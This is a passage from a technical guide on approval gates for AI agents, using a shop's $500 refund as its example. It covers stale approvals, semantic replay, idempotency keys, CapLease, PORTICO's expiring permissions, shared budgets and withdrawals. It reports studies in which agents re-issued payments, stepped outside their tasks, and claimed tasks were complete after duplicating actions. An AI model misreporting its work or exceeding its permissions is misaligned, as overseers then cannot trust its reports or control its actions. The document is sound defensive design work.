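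*Guarded Commits* falls somewhere in between. Its check at the commit point has four conditions:

- The run passed through the approval step that the policy requires for its path.
- The decision came under the version of the policy that the system fixed at the start.
- The item about to take effect has the approved digest.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets its own rules.

The second condition is a matter of choice. Fixing the policy at the start makes the record easy to audit, since anyone can see later which rules applied. But if the shop lowers its refund limit at noon, a refund that entered the system at 11:00 still falls under the old limit. One of the 17 advisories treated much the same behaviour as a flaw. For payments, it seems better to record the old policy for the audit but apply the current rules before any money moves.

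There is also less evidence for *Guarded Commits* than for the version checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their check of approval steps on 999 artificial workflow plans, and it made no mistakes. They also recomputed the digests of 252,386 stored items, and all of them matched. They haven't yet compared the design with a working approval system.

### The cost of rechecking

The computer time is negligible compared with the minutes or hours a supervisor takes. A full decision in Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds on one developer's computer, and PunkGo's procedure took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro's complete path, which includes a reservation between two services, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Using the five-part check instead of a simpler one added less than one millisecond on average.

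Refused work is the larger drawback. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once in Santos-Grueiro's tests, only one succeeded each time, because its write raised the version and made the other 15 writes out of date. When each worker had its own record and enough time, all of them succeeded. A milder form could easily happen at the shop. If the supervisor approves a refund and a voucher together at version 7 and the voucher goes out first, the order moves to version 8 and the refund becomes stale. All five models in Santos-Grueiro's tests had this problem when they grouped two approved writes in one message.

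Many refusals are also unnecessary. A version number that rises with every change makes an approval stale when someone corrects a typing error in the delivery notes. Suppose records like order 1042 change at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ changes an hour, and an approval takes $t$ hours from the supervisor's first look to the payment. The chance that the approval is stale by then is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

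With one change every 48 hours and a delay of four hours, the chance that a change invalidates the approval is about 8%. If only one change in ten affects the refund and the gate ignores the others, the chance falls to about 0.8%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the gate should check only relevant facts. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the gate refused nine harmless actions when it checked a counter for the whole service, but allowed all nine when it checked only the facts relevant to each.

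The shop could therefore keep a second version number that rises only when something relevant to refunds changes, such as the amount paid, earlier refunds or the customer's payment account. But any fact left off this list can change without making the approval stale. It is better to start with a version number that covers the whole order and exclude a field only after staff have seen it cause pointless refusals.

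When the gate refuses a stale approval, it should show the supervisor what has changed since she decided. If her screen shows that a colleague refunded $200 by telephone at 14:10, she can approve a $300 refund in a few seconds. The $300 refund is a new action with its own digest, based on version 8.

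## Making one approval count once

A refund can pass all of these checks twice. Suppose the supervisor approves the $500 refund, and the shop's program issues a single-use token that lets the agent request the payment. The payment service pays the customer, but its confirmation never reaches the shop. The agent's request times out without showing whether the payment went through, so the agent proposes the refund again. The program finds a valid approval and issues a new token, and the customer receives another $500. The version check passes because the shop's database has no record of the first payment, so order 1042 is still at version 7. The digests also match because the refund is the same.

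### Why single-use tokens fail

In the narrow sense, *replay* means resubmitting a valid signed request to repeat its effect. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends that every signed request include an expiry time and a unique identifier, often called a *nonce*. The receiver records each nonce and rejects repeats, which stops anyone from reusing a copy of the first token. But the second payment comes with a second token that has a new nonce, so the receiver accepts it and one approval results in two payments.

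Signatures don't help either. The Agent Payments Protocol gives agents signed mandates that expire. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), these features guarantee that a mandate is genuine, unaltered and unexpired. The shop's second token could have all three properties.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this failure *semantic replay* and measured how often agents risk it by proposing an equivalent action again after an uncertain outcome. They tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each combination, for 10,152 runs in total. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous reply and 24% after a delegation or restart.

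A repeated proposal doesn't always lead to a repeated payment. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, told six leading models to do everything exactly once and counted what simulated services did over 25,930 runs. When a request had timed out after taking effect, the models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually looked up the result before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, the look-up found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. The supervisor can't rely on the agent to mention a duplicate, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

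### Counting uses of the approval

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of a token. It identifies an approval $\alpha$ by three things:

$$\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the action, including the user it is for, the operation, all the arguments and the target. The confirmation event $e_u$ is the supervisor's one decision to approve, and $b$ is the number of uses she allowed, which is 1 for the refund.

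CapLease also records which agent may act, in which session and under which version of the policy, but a change in these details doesn't create a new approval. If the agent restarts and requests the refund again, CapLease returns the existing record. A second $500 refund on the same order still needs its own decision, which gives it a different $e_u$.

Counting an approval only once depends on identifying each confirmation correctly. If the supervisor's browser sends her click twice and the shop's software gives each copy a new identifier, the software will count one decision as two approvals. Xu and colleagues therefore require repeated answers to the same prompt to carry the same identifier. They also assume that nobody rolls back the records. If the shop restores last night's backup of its approvals after a disk failure, approvals that the agent used this morning may become usable again.

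Each permitted use moves through three states, which correspond roughly to "approved", "executing" and "done" in the gate's own state machine:

1. **Issued.** The supervisor confirms the refund, and CapLease stores one use.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the payment request goes out, a conditional write changes the use from issued to prepared. If two workers try this at once, only one succeeds. CapLease then computes an idempotency key for the request.
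3. **Committed.** The payment service returns a receipt containing the same key, and CapLease marks the use as finished.

The key is

$$k = H(\nu \parallel j \parallel \text{tool}),$$

a hash of the record's identifier $\nu$, the number $j$ of the use and the name of the tool. Nothing in it depends on the token, the session or the time, so every retry of this use has the same key. When the confirmation goes missing, the use stays prepared. A timeout never turns it back into an issued one, and recovery sends the same request again with the same $k$.

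### The bound that depends on the payment service

Let $N_{\text{issue}}$ be the number of uses that CapLease makes available for an approval, $N_{\text{admit}}$ the number it lets through to execution, and $N_{\text{effect}}$ the number of effects in the outside world. CapLease is meant to keep each of these at or below $b$, through the chain

$$N_{\text{effect}} \leq N_{\text{admit}} \leq N_{\text{issue}} \leq b.$$

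Allowing only one record for each pair of action and confirmation bounds the uses issued. The conditional write bounds the uses admitted. Both happen in the shop's own database. The bound on effects needs the payment service to recognise $k$ and return the first result instead of paying again. For the refund with the lost confirmation and one retry, the counts are:

| | Service honours the key | Service ignores the key |
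|---|---|---|
| Uses issued | 1 | 1 |
| Uses admitted | 1 | 1 |
| Refunds paid | 1 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, the shop's records contain no errors, but the customer still has $1,000. If a refund through such a service times out, it should stay at "outcome unknown" until the finance team has settled it.

Some services also accept requests that are safe to repeat. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends operations of the form "set to X" over "increase by X", because repeating a "set to X" operation changes nothing. If the payment service accepts a request to set the total refunded on order 1042 to $500, the total is still $500 after the request is sent twice.

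### How long a key protects

Many payment companies accept idempotency keys, but their rules differ. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, recommends that a service reject a key reused with different contents, and report a conflict if the first request is still running. It also warns that a client can't assume a service respects the key, so the shop has to read the service's documentation and test how it handles repeated keys.

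Keys expire as well. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe can remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a removed key as new. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and the payment company Nuvei keeps them for fifteen minutes. If the gate sends the refund on Friday evening, crashes, and resends it on Monday with the same key, any of these three companies could pay the customer twice.

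Stripe's older interface stores the first result even when it is a server error, and returns the same error on every repeat. A builder who keeps getting the error may try a new key, but the service will treat that as a new refund. Stripe's newer interface retries failed requests instead.

A usable rule from *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) is that a retry is justified if the original key is still valid for the same request, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

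Li proves that no amount of checking can replace the key. If the first refund request is lost, an agent that always gets the refund paid must eventually send another, say within an hour. If the first request is instead delayed and arrives after two hours, the agent sees the same things during the first hour, so it still sends a second request and the customer receives the refund twice.

Waiting longer works if the shop knows the longest possible delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a policy that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted keys and a small program attached them, 94% of runs were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

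### Who chooses the key

The gate should create the key, because models don't reliably keep it. When Li offered keys on every action, agents used them in 98% of runs without further prompting, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In 432 cases, agents re-sent a request with its original key while the first was still in transit, and none of these produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from 68% of the 56 cases where the first attempt had no key, and from both cases where the agent made up a new key for the retry.

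Small differences in wording can also affect whether a model reuses the right key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request and its valid key, and the model reused the key in all 40 trials. When they added an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it reused the valid one in only 10 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly, but a shop shouldn't have to choose its model on this basis.

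A key computed from the wrong facts can also fail. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. If a second agent takes over or the retry falls into the next slot, the key changes and the action could run twice. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) derives the key from selected input fields, so two legitimate $500 refunds on order 1042 within a day could share a key, and the customer would get only one. CapLease avoids both problems because its key comes from the approval record.

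Even with a perfect key, the shop may not know whether an action took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a single-author study unrelated to CapLease, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's runtime after an effect had occurred but before the runtime had recorded it. With idempotency keys but no check of the service's records after the crash, there were no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes remained ambiguous. Adding that check resolved all of them. The full set of safeguards, which also included sealed logs, cut throughput to about a seventh of an unprotected runtime's. On the Linux machine, that was still about 42 actions a second, far more than any supervisor will approve.

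### What the CapLease tests establish

Xu and colleagues tested several controls on the 4,036 repeated proposals. The ordinary single-use token system rejected every reuse of an old token but issued a fresh one every time the agent asked, because it tracked only token identifiers. SUDP, a protocol that ties each single-use grant to one exact operation, also issued a new grant for the same confirmation, so tying a grant to the exact action doesn't by itself limit how often the action happens. CapLease blocked all the repeats and still let every legitimate first action through.

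The next test killed and restarted the program in 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. No used approval became usable again, and as long as the protected service honoured the key, no effect happened twice. In a control test with a service that ignored the key, effects did happen twice. A further 7,896 tests allowed 1, 2, 5 or 10 uses, and none exceeded its limit. All 1,128 legitimate configurations among them could use their full allowance, so CapLease didn't stay within the limits by refusing everything.

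For a builder, the most useful comparison is between CapLease and what Xu and colleagues call a Server Ledger. CapLease gives the executing program a signed document containing the action, the confirmation and the limits. The Server Ledger keeps the same records and makes the same state changes, but gives the program only an authenticated reference to them. Both passed all 282 cases in each of eleven tests, including one where eight workers competed for a single use. The protection therefore comes from the durable record rather than the token. A team that already keeps its approvals in a database can add the confirmation identifier and the number of uses there, without a new kind of token. The signed document may still be useful when separate systems need to inspect the terms of an approval.

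These tests show that the program works as designed, under assumptions that a real deployment could violate. CapLease also limits only the uses of an approval and doesn't check whether the approval was sound. When Xu and colleagues wrongly marked tools with outside effects as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

The feedback an agent gets after a refusal also matters. On 100 tasks under attack, agents finished 9 safely when they got a bare refusal, 37 when they got structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan. For the refund, the gate could reply that the first attempt is still unresolved and that the agent shouldn't propose another payment.

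### When two calls are the same action

CapLease can detect a repeat only if it identifies both calls as the same action. A standard form like the one behind the digest handles differences in spelling, but some equivalent calls differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. With rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent calls that passed as new actions fell from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules never treated two calls with different effects as the same action, but with 324 such pairs tested, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%.

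*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent may also respond to a timeout by altering the arguments, splitting the request or switching tools. The shop's agent might propose two refunds of $250, or a bank transfer of $500. Neither has the same digest as the original refund, but either would pay the customer twice for one broken parcel.

*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) describes a method for labelling records of what agents did. The method compares actions by their goal, main output, change of state and preconditions, and ignores the wording and the tool's address. This is closer to what the supervisor means by "the same refund", but it relies on a human annotator's judgement, so a gate can't run it as a test.

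If the gate treats a repeat as a new action, the supervisor gets another request, and she may well approve it because the first payment seems to have failed. Treating more requests as the same action would let one action go through on another's approval, so the shop should instead catch these repeats by checking for unresolved payments on the same order. While any payment on order 1042 has an unknown outcome, the gate can hold every other refund, transfer or voucher on that order, even one covered by a standing permission. The supervisor's screen should show the unresolved payment next to the new request.

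### One limit for several agents

Suppose a user lets an agent buy one item, and the agent gives two helpers permission to buy one item each. Each helper stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items. The manager's loans to six deputies could exceed his limit in the same way. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents who check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget.

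A shared ledger can keep agents within the approved total by checking it before each purchase commits. Alternatively, each agent can get a fixed share, with the shares adding up to the total. Fixed shares let agents work without contacting each other, but one agent can't use what another leaves unspent. Approval for a single item can't be divided, so either one agent holds it or all the agents must reserve the item through the same ledger.

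A spending limit written into a credential doesn't by itself cap total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agents' identities, a token can limit an agent's spending to 50 cents, but the verifier doesn't add up what the agent has spent. The protocol leaves that to the surrounding software. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, instead subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper.

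Lost confirmations cause trouble here as well. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how two permitted payments turn into three:

1. A coordinator may make two payments and gives agents A and B one each.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment request, but no reply arrives.
4. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its unused payment.
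5. B receives that payment and makes it.
6. A's original request finally goes through.

The mistake is in the fourth step, where the coordinator treats silence as proof that no money moved. Zhu and Wang require the shared account to balance at all times:

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}.$$

The money for A's payment is quarantined as soon as the payment may have gone out, and becomes available again only with authoritative proof that the payment had no effect and can't have one later. If nobody can ever find out whether it took effect, the coordinator writes the money off as forfeited. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) has a similar rule that neither a timeout nor a missing receipt can release a reservation. Some of the budget may go unused as a result.

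If both helpers pass the permission to buy the item to a third agent, the same accounting still limits that agent to buying one. Zhu and Wang also show that when agents lose contact, a unit that nobody holds exclusively can't stay available to all of them without the risk of overspending. A helper that already holds the permission can buy the item during the outage, but the other has to wait until it can reach the ledger again.

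## Setting expiry times

An approval that can be used only once can still take effect too late. Suppose the supervisor approves the $500 refund, but the payment program breaks down before it reaches order 1042. A colleague gives the customer a replacement over the counter and doesn't record it. Three weeks later, someone repairs the program. The approval is unused and the order is still at version 7, so every check of the recorded facts passes and the program pays the refund. An expiry time on the approval would have prevented the payment.

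A gate needs three separate time limits:

| | Pending request | Approval | Standing permission or loan of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the gate saves the request | When the approver decides | When someone grants it |
| At the end | The request expires and no money moves | The refund needs a new decision | Later actions wait for a person again |
| What should set the length | Approvers' working hours, the customer's patience, the life of the saved run | The normal time to pay, and how fast unrecorded facts change | The length of the job, and the total harm the allowed actions could do |
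| At the invented shop | End of the next working day | 15 minutes | One week for the manager's loan to his deputy |

One timer can't properly limit both how long a request waits for an answer and how long an approval stays usable. If a 24-hour limit starts with the request and the supervisor approves it after an hour, her approval stays usable for another 23 hours. Yet a request made on Friday evening expires before she returns on Monday.

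### How long a request may wait

The clock should start when the gate saves the request. If it started when the supervisor opened the request, a request that nobody opened would never expire. If the shop counts in working time, a refund proposed at 18:00 on Friday expires at 17:00 on Monday.

Deployed products differ widely in how long they wait for approval. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management gives staff powerful administrator roles for limited periods. According to Microsoft, approvers have 24 hours to answer a request for such a role, and customers cannot change this limit. If the time runs out, the person has to submit a new request. The approval step in AWS's Systems Manager waits seven days by default and at most 30, according to AWS. GitHub, which hosts software projects and can run their releases, lets a release wait up to 30 days for approval.

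GitHub also limits the whole run to 35 days, including time spent waiting. If a release needs two approvals in a row and each approver takes 20 days, GitHub cancels the run on day 35, although neither approver was late. CircleCI's *Understanding Approval Jobs* describes a worse mismatch, in which people have 90 days to approve a CircleCI job but the saved files that later jobs may need expire after 15 days. An approval on day 20 is still in time, but the next job fails if it needs those files. A request should therefore expire before anything it depends on.

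### When nobody answers

When an approval request expires, the safest outcome is that nothing happens. AWS's release pipelines mark an approval step as failed after seven days without a response, according to AWS, and the approval step in Elastic's workflows fails after 24 hours by default. The shop should record an unanswered refund request as "expired", not "refused", because nobody has judged it. Otherwise the agent may tell the customer that a supervisor reviewed and rejected the complaint. Limiting how often the agent can propose the same refund after an expiry also helps, because duplicate requests could otherwise pile up while the supervisor is on holiday.

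Passing the request to another approver suits cases where delay hurts the customer. In an example from Inngest, which makes software for long-running processes, the first reviewer has four hours to answer. The program then alerts a second person and waits up to four more hours. It accepts any answer with the same approval identifier during either wait, so the first reviewer's answer in the fifth hour still counts. That seems right for the shop, provided the gate still checks that whoever answers is allowed to approve $500. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours and turns to a manager after 24, with a limit of seven days.

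The gate could also keep waiting. This does no direct harm, and it's reasonable when nobody needs the work soon and the relevant facts hardly change. But old requests pile up, and people may be tempted to clear a long list all at once. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a button that starts all waiting jobs for the chosen environments without the usual approvals, unless the owner has disabled this for administrators. The button works only on pending jobs, so a shorter time limit leaves fewer old jobs for it to release.

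If an action goes ahead when nobody answers, approvers can block it but their approval isn't required. In the content system Kentico, a web page can move to the next step of its workflow if nobody acts in time, which is harmless for most pages. n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, has an optional time limit on its waiting step, after which the workflow resumes automatically. A builder could easily set a one-day limit expecting the workflow to stop, when in fact the next step would pay a refund. That step has to check that someone approved the refund, because the wait can also end without approval.

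Proceeding can be defended when waiting is more dangerous than acting. Let $q$ be the chance that the proposed action is right, $D$ the loss from delay if it is right, and $W$ the loss from going ahead if it is wrong. Proceeding has the lower expected loss when

$$qD > (1-q)W.$$

Elastic's example is a request to isolate a computer, meaning to cut it off from the network after a security alert. The step fails if nobody answers. Suppose 60% of such alerts are correct, an infection that spreads overnight costs $20,000, and a needless isolation costs $300 in staff time. Leaving the computer connected overnight would then cost $12,000 on average, compared with $120 for isolating it. A company might well let the isolation go ahead after ten minutes without an answer, though it would have to exclude machines that people can't do without, such as those in an operating theatre.

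For the refund, suppose the agent is right 98% of the time, a day's delay costs the shop $5 of goodwill, and a wrong refund costs $500. The expected cost is $4.90 for waiting and $10 for paying, so the refund should wait. But if the delay cost $11, the formula would favour paying. The shop should therefore also act without an answer only when it can undo the action, which rules out the refund however much a delay costs. When it does act without an answer, it should tell someone immediately. If the shop would be content for an action to go out every time nobody looks, it probably doesn't need an approval gate for that action.

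### Answers that arrive late

Suppose the supervisor presses Approve at 17:02 on Monday, two minutes after the refund expired. A background job that marks old requests as expired may not have run yet, so the database could still list the refund as pending. The conditional write that records her decision should check the deadline itself:

```
UPDATE actions
SET state = 'approved', decided_by = 'supervisor',
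    usable_until = now() + interval '15 minutes'
WHERE id = 'refund-1042' AND state = 'pending'
  AND pending_until > now()
```

No row matches, so her click releases nothing. Her screen should show that the request expired at 17:00 and that the shop has paid nothing, and offer her a new request with the current facts. Reviving the old request would be simpler, but the time limit would then depend on how often the background job runs.

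When a late answer fails, the gate has to look up the reason, because the error may not show it. In AWS Step Functions, which runs long processes, a program reports an outside decision by sending back a token. *SendTaskSuccess* lists the same error, TaskTimedOut, for an expired token and for a task that has already closed. The difference matters to the supervisor because the customer could still be waiting for a $500 refund in the first case, while in the second the manager could have approved it an hour ago.

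A late refusal deserves more attention than a late approval because the supervisor may have noticed something wrong with the complaint. The refusal doesn't change the expired request, but the gate should save it and show it beside any new proposal for the same refund.

### Credentials that lapse during the wait

A program waiting for approval may hold a login or access token that expires before the request does. In *Step functions task token expires after 6.5h*, a post on AWS's forum, a user describes a task with an eight-hour limit that failed after six hours and 35 minutes. Raising the limit to ten hours made no difference. The error was an expired security token in the request, which points to the caller's credential rather than the token that identifies the task, which the user had first suspected.

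GitHub's release jobs avoid most of this problem. A job can read the secrets of a protected environment only after someone has approved it, so it doesn't hold them while it waits up to 30 days for approval. The shop's gate can likewise fetch the payment credential just before it sends the refund. If the payment service still rejects the credential and confirms that it paid nothing, the refund goes back to "approved" and the gate can fetch a new credential. The new credential doesn't extend the approval, so if the 15 minutes have passed by then, the supervisor has to decide again.

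### How long an approval stays usable

The version check already catches a recorded change, such as the telephone refund. An expiry time is for the changes that never reach the record, like the replacement over the counter. Suppose such changes happen to an order at an average rate of $\mu$ an hour, and the shop accepts a small chance $r$ that one occurs between the approval and the payment. The limit should then be about

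$$t \approx \frac{r}{\mu}.$$

With one unrecorded change every 500 hours and an accepted chance of 0.1%, the time limit can be at most half an hour. It must also be longer than an ordinary payment takes. If nearly all refunds leave within three minutes of approval, 15 minutes is a comfortable choice. These rates are invented, and a real shop would have to guess $\mu$ from its own complaints about wrong refunds.

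The expiry period starts when the supervisor makes her decision, but she may have read the facts much earlier. If she opens the request at 9:00 and approves it at 13:00, a 15-minute approval is valid until 13:15, even though it is based on what she read at 9:00. If the page was loaded more than a few minutes ago, it should reload the order before accepting a decision.

A refund can expire only before the gate marks it as executing. A refund in the "outcome unknown" state stays in that state when the 15 minutes end, and can expire only after it returns to "approved".

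Builders may have to add an expiry time for approvals themselves. In work on commit-time authorisation, Santos-Grueiro found that LangGraph keeps an answered approval with no expiry. GitHub starts an approved job once any other conditions are met, but a job for a company's own machines can queue for up to 24 hours, so a release may begin a day after someone approved it.

### Expiry across two services

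An approval service and a payment service may run on different machines with slightly different clocks. One way to connect them is a *reservation*, a single-use permission for one exact refund that the approval service issues and the payment service accepts until a stated time. If each clock is within $e$ of true time, Santos-Grueiro proves that a reservation valid for $t$ can take effect at most $t + 2e$ after its issue. The argument is short:

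1. The approval service issues the reservation at true time $T$. Its clock may be fast by $e$, so the expiry time it writes may be as late as $T + e + t$.
2. The payment service's clock may be slow by $e$, so it may not show that expiry time until $T + t + 2e$.

With a validity of 15 minutes and clocks within 2 seconds, the latest possible use is 15 minutes and 4 seconds after issue. The worst case looks like this:

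| True time | Approval service's clock | Payment service's clock | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 14:00:02 | 13:59:58 | The approval service issues the reservation, to expire at 14:15:02 |
| 14:03:00 | 14:03:02 | 14:02:58 | The supervisor withdraws her approval |
| 14:15:03 | 14:15:05 | 14:15:01 | The payment service would still pay |
| 14:15:04 | 14:15:06 | 14:15:02 | The reservation expires |

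With the errors the other way round, the reservation would last only 14 minutes and 56 seconds.

The withdrawal at 14:03 matters much more than the four extra seconds, because the payment service checks only the reservation and can still send the $500 at any time in the next 12 minutes. Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked model includes a case like this, in which a reservation outlasts the approval behind it. To end the reservation sooner, the services must either have a way to cancel it or coordinate each payment.

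A shorter reservation leaves less time for this. The supervisor's approval can stay usable for 15 minutes in the approval service. When the refund is ready to go, the service checks the approval and then issues a reservation that lasts a few seconds. Santos-Grueiro measured how short a reservation can be, using sixteen workers that each changed a separate record. When all the workers ran in one program, a reservation took a median of 342 milliseconds to reach the point of use, and almost no 100-millisecond reservations succeeded. When each worker ran in its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of 100-millisecond reservations succeeded, as did all one-second reservations.

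Those machines had clocks less than a millisecond apart. At the shop, the two clocks may disagree by 4 seconds, so a one-second reservation could already have expired when it arrives. The reservation has to last longer than $2e$ (4 seconds here) plus the time the request takes to arrive. If the request takes up to a second, the minimum is 5 seconds. A 10-second reservation leaves some margin, and a payment could then still go through for at most 14 seconds after the approval is withdrawn.

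### Standing permissions

A standing permission needs an expiry time more than a single approval does, because it keeps allowing new actions after the person who granted it has forgotten about it. Standing permissions in coding agents often have no end date. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in the same repository, according to Anthropic, which calls this permanent in an earlier table. Permission to edit files ends with the session. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, users can limit an approval to the current session or choose "Always Allow", which also survives a restart. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes commands for reviewing saved approvals and clearing them all, but users have to remember to run them.

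The effect of a saved rule may change even though the rule stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that allows `npm test` with any arguments. That command runs whatever test script the project contains when it is run.

A session isn't a very precise limit, since one may last ten minutes and another may stay open for a week. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, is stricter. According to GitHub, it asks for approval again in every new session and when the user resumes an old one.

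Microsoft's administrator roles show that an end date is practical. *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes a setting that lets an organisation limit each activation of a role to a maximum of between 1 and 24 hours. The 24-hour limit for approving a request is separate. A sample request for a related kind of role is for five and a half hours. Longer assignments can also expire. According to Microsoft, the system sends warnings 14 days and one day before the end, and an expired assignment can stay on the list for up to 30 days for renewal.

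The shop could set its standing permission for $10 vouchers to expire after three months. Two weeks before that date, the manager would get a message showing how many vouchers the agent has issued and their total cost, and would have to renew the permission by hand. If the permission renewed automatically, the expiry date would have no effect. The authority the manager has lent his deputy expires on its own date, or earlier if the manager's own authority ends.

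### Permissions that end with a subtask

Sometimes no date fits, because the need for a permission ends when a piece of work is finished. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a system called PORTICO that withdraws a coding agent's temporary permissions at that point. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. It starts with access to one source file, a test file and the command that runs the tests.
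2. It finds that a second source file must change too, and requests access. The written rules for the task foresee this, so PORTICO grants it.
3. The agent edits the second file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO takes the access away. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses.

The event that ends a permission must come from a source the agent can't fake. PORTICO accepts a test run that it started itself, a signal from the software that manages the task, or a decision by an authenticated person. The permission doesn't end just because the model writes that the subtask is complete. Once ended, a permission can be restored only after a new event of this kind, such as a person's approval.

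Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never ended them. Both finished all ten runs of one test without going outside the task. When the agent then tried to read a file again after its permission should have ended, PORTICO refused and the other version allowed it in all ten runs. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write to a file too late, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version allowed them all. Six further cases with a live model, which included changes to version control and network traffic, had the same result.

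These results are close to what the design guarantees, since one version had the rule and the other did not. They don't measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions. On 14 tasks in real software projects, no agent broke the rules under any of the six systems compared, including one with full access, although each task ran only once.

The drawback of ending permissions early is easier to see. In 42 other runs on such projects, agents finished every task when permissions lasted to the end but only 31 when PORTICO ended them early. Some permissions ended too soon, some tasks had no trusted way to renew them, and some agents didn't ask again. In a larger set of 185 runs, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. That gap also reflects PORTICO's narrower starting permissions, and some of the fixed list's extra successes came from letting agents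 go outside the task, which happened in about 8% of runs. Most of these runs used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. With stronger models, ending permissions early didn't reduce completions, but that was tested on only three tasks, too few to rely on.

At the shop, the agent might need the courier's damage reports while it handles the complaint about order 1042. Its permission to read them could end when the payment service confirms the refund or a member of staff closes the complaint, but not when the agent writes that it has finished. The permission also needs a fixed limit, such as two days, in case the run crashes and neither event happens. If the customer writes again the next morning, a new message on the same complaint could count as a trusted event that reopens access, so the agent can continue legitimate work.

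## Withdrawing authority while work is under way

Sometimes the shop needs to revoke an approval, which means withdrawing it before it expires. Suppose the supervisor approves the $500 refund at 14:00, and at 14:03 a colleague recognises the photo of the broken parcel from two earlier complaints. The supervisor now wants to revoke her approval, but how much that can still prevent depends on how far the refund has got.

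### What a withdrawal can still stop

| State of the refund | What a withdrawal can prevent | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Any approval of this request | Close the request, and show the reason if the agent proposes the refund again |
| Approved, not started | The payment | Mark the refund as withdrawn before it can start |
| Executing, or outcome unknown | Only a further attempt | Save the withdrawal, stop resending, and look up what happened |
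| Done | Nothing | Treat recovering the money as a new action |

The third row needs care because a gate that is missing a confirmation may normally recover by sending the same request again with the same idempotency key. This is safe while the approval stands, but once the supervisor has withdrawn it, the repeat would pay the customer for the first time if the original request never arrived. After a withdrawal, the gate should therefore only look up the payment. If the records show no refund and none can still arrive, the gate moves the refund straight to "withdrawn" instead of returning it to "approved" as it normally would.

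*CancelTask*, part of the defence company Anduril's task system, makes a similar distinction. The system immediately cancels a task it hasn't yet sent to an agent. Once it has sent the task, the agent decides whether cancelling is still possible, and if not, it must report a rejection with the reason. The shop's supervisor needs an equally clear answer, because "withdrawal received" could mean that she stopped the payment or that she was too late.

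A withdrawal also has to cover later uses of the same approval. In 2024 the makers of Jenkins, a program for building and releasing software, disclosed a flaw that let users rerun an old job after someone had withdrawn approval of its script. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the faulty version ran the job after the withdrawal and the repaired version blocked it.

### One record for the withdrawal and the payment

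The version check on order 1042 doesn't detect a withdrawal, because the supervisor's change of mind leaves the order at version 7. The gate has to check the approval itself, and it has to do so in the same record that the withdrawal changes. With the shop's table of actions, the withdrawal is another conditional write:

```
UPDATE actions
SET state = 'withdrawn', withdrawn_by = 'supervisor'
WHERE id = 'refund-1042' AND state IN ('pending', 'approved')
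```

The gate starts a payment by changing the same row from "approved" to "executing". The database performs one of these writes first, and only two results are possible:

- If the withdrawal comes first, the gate finds no approved refund and sends nothing.
- If the gate comes first, the withdrawal changes no row. The supervisor's screen should show that the payment has started, and the gate saves her withdrawal in case the payment fails.

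The outcome depends on whether the withdrawal or the gate's request reaches the database first. A person may press the button to withdraw approval a tenth of a second before the gate starts the payment and still be too late if her request takes longer to arrive. The payment then goes ahead, but everyone can see afterwards what happened and who has to call the payment company.

Without a shared record, a third result is possible. The supervisor sees "withdrawn", but the payment still goes through. This can happen if she withdraws approval after the gate checks it but before the payment is made, the same interval in which the telephone refund could occur. It can also happen if a reservation stays valid after the approval behind it has ended.

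### Cancelled, stopped and revoked

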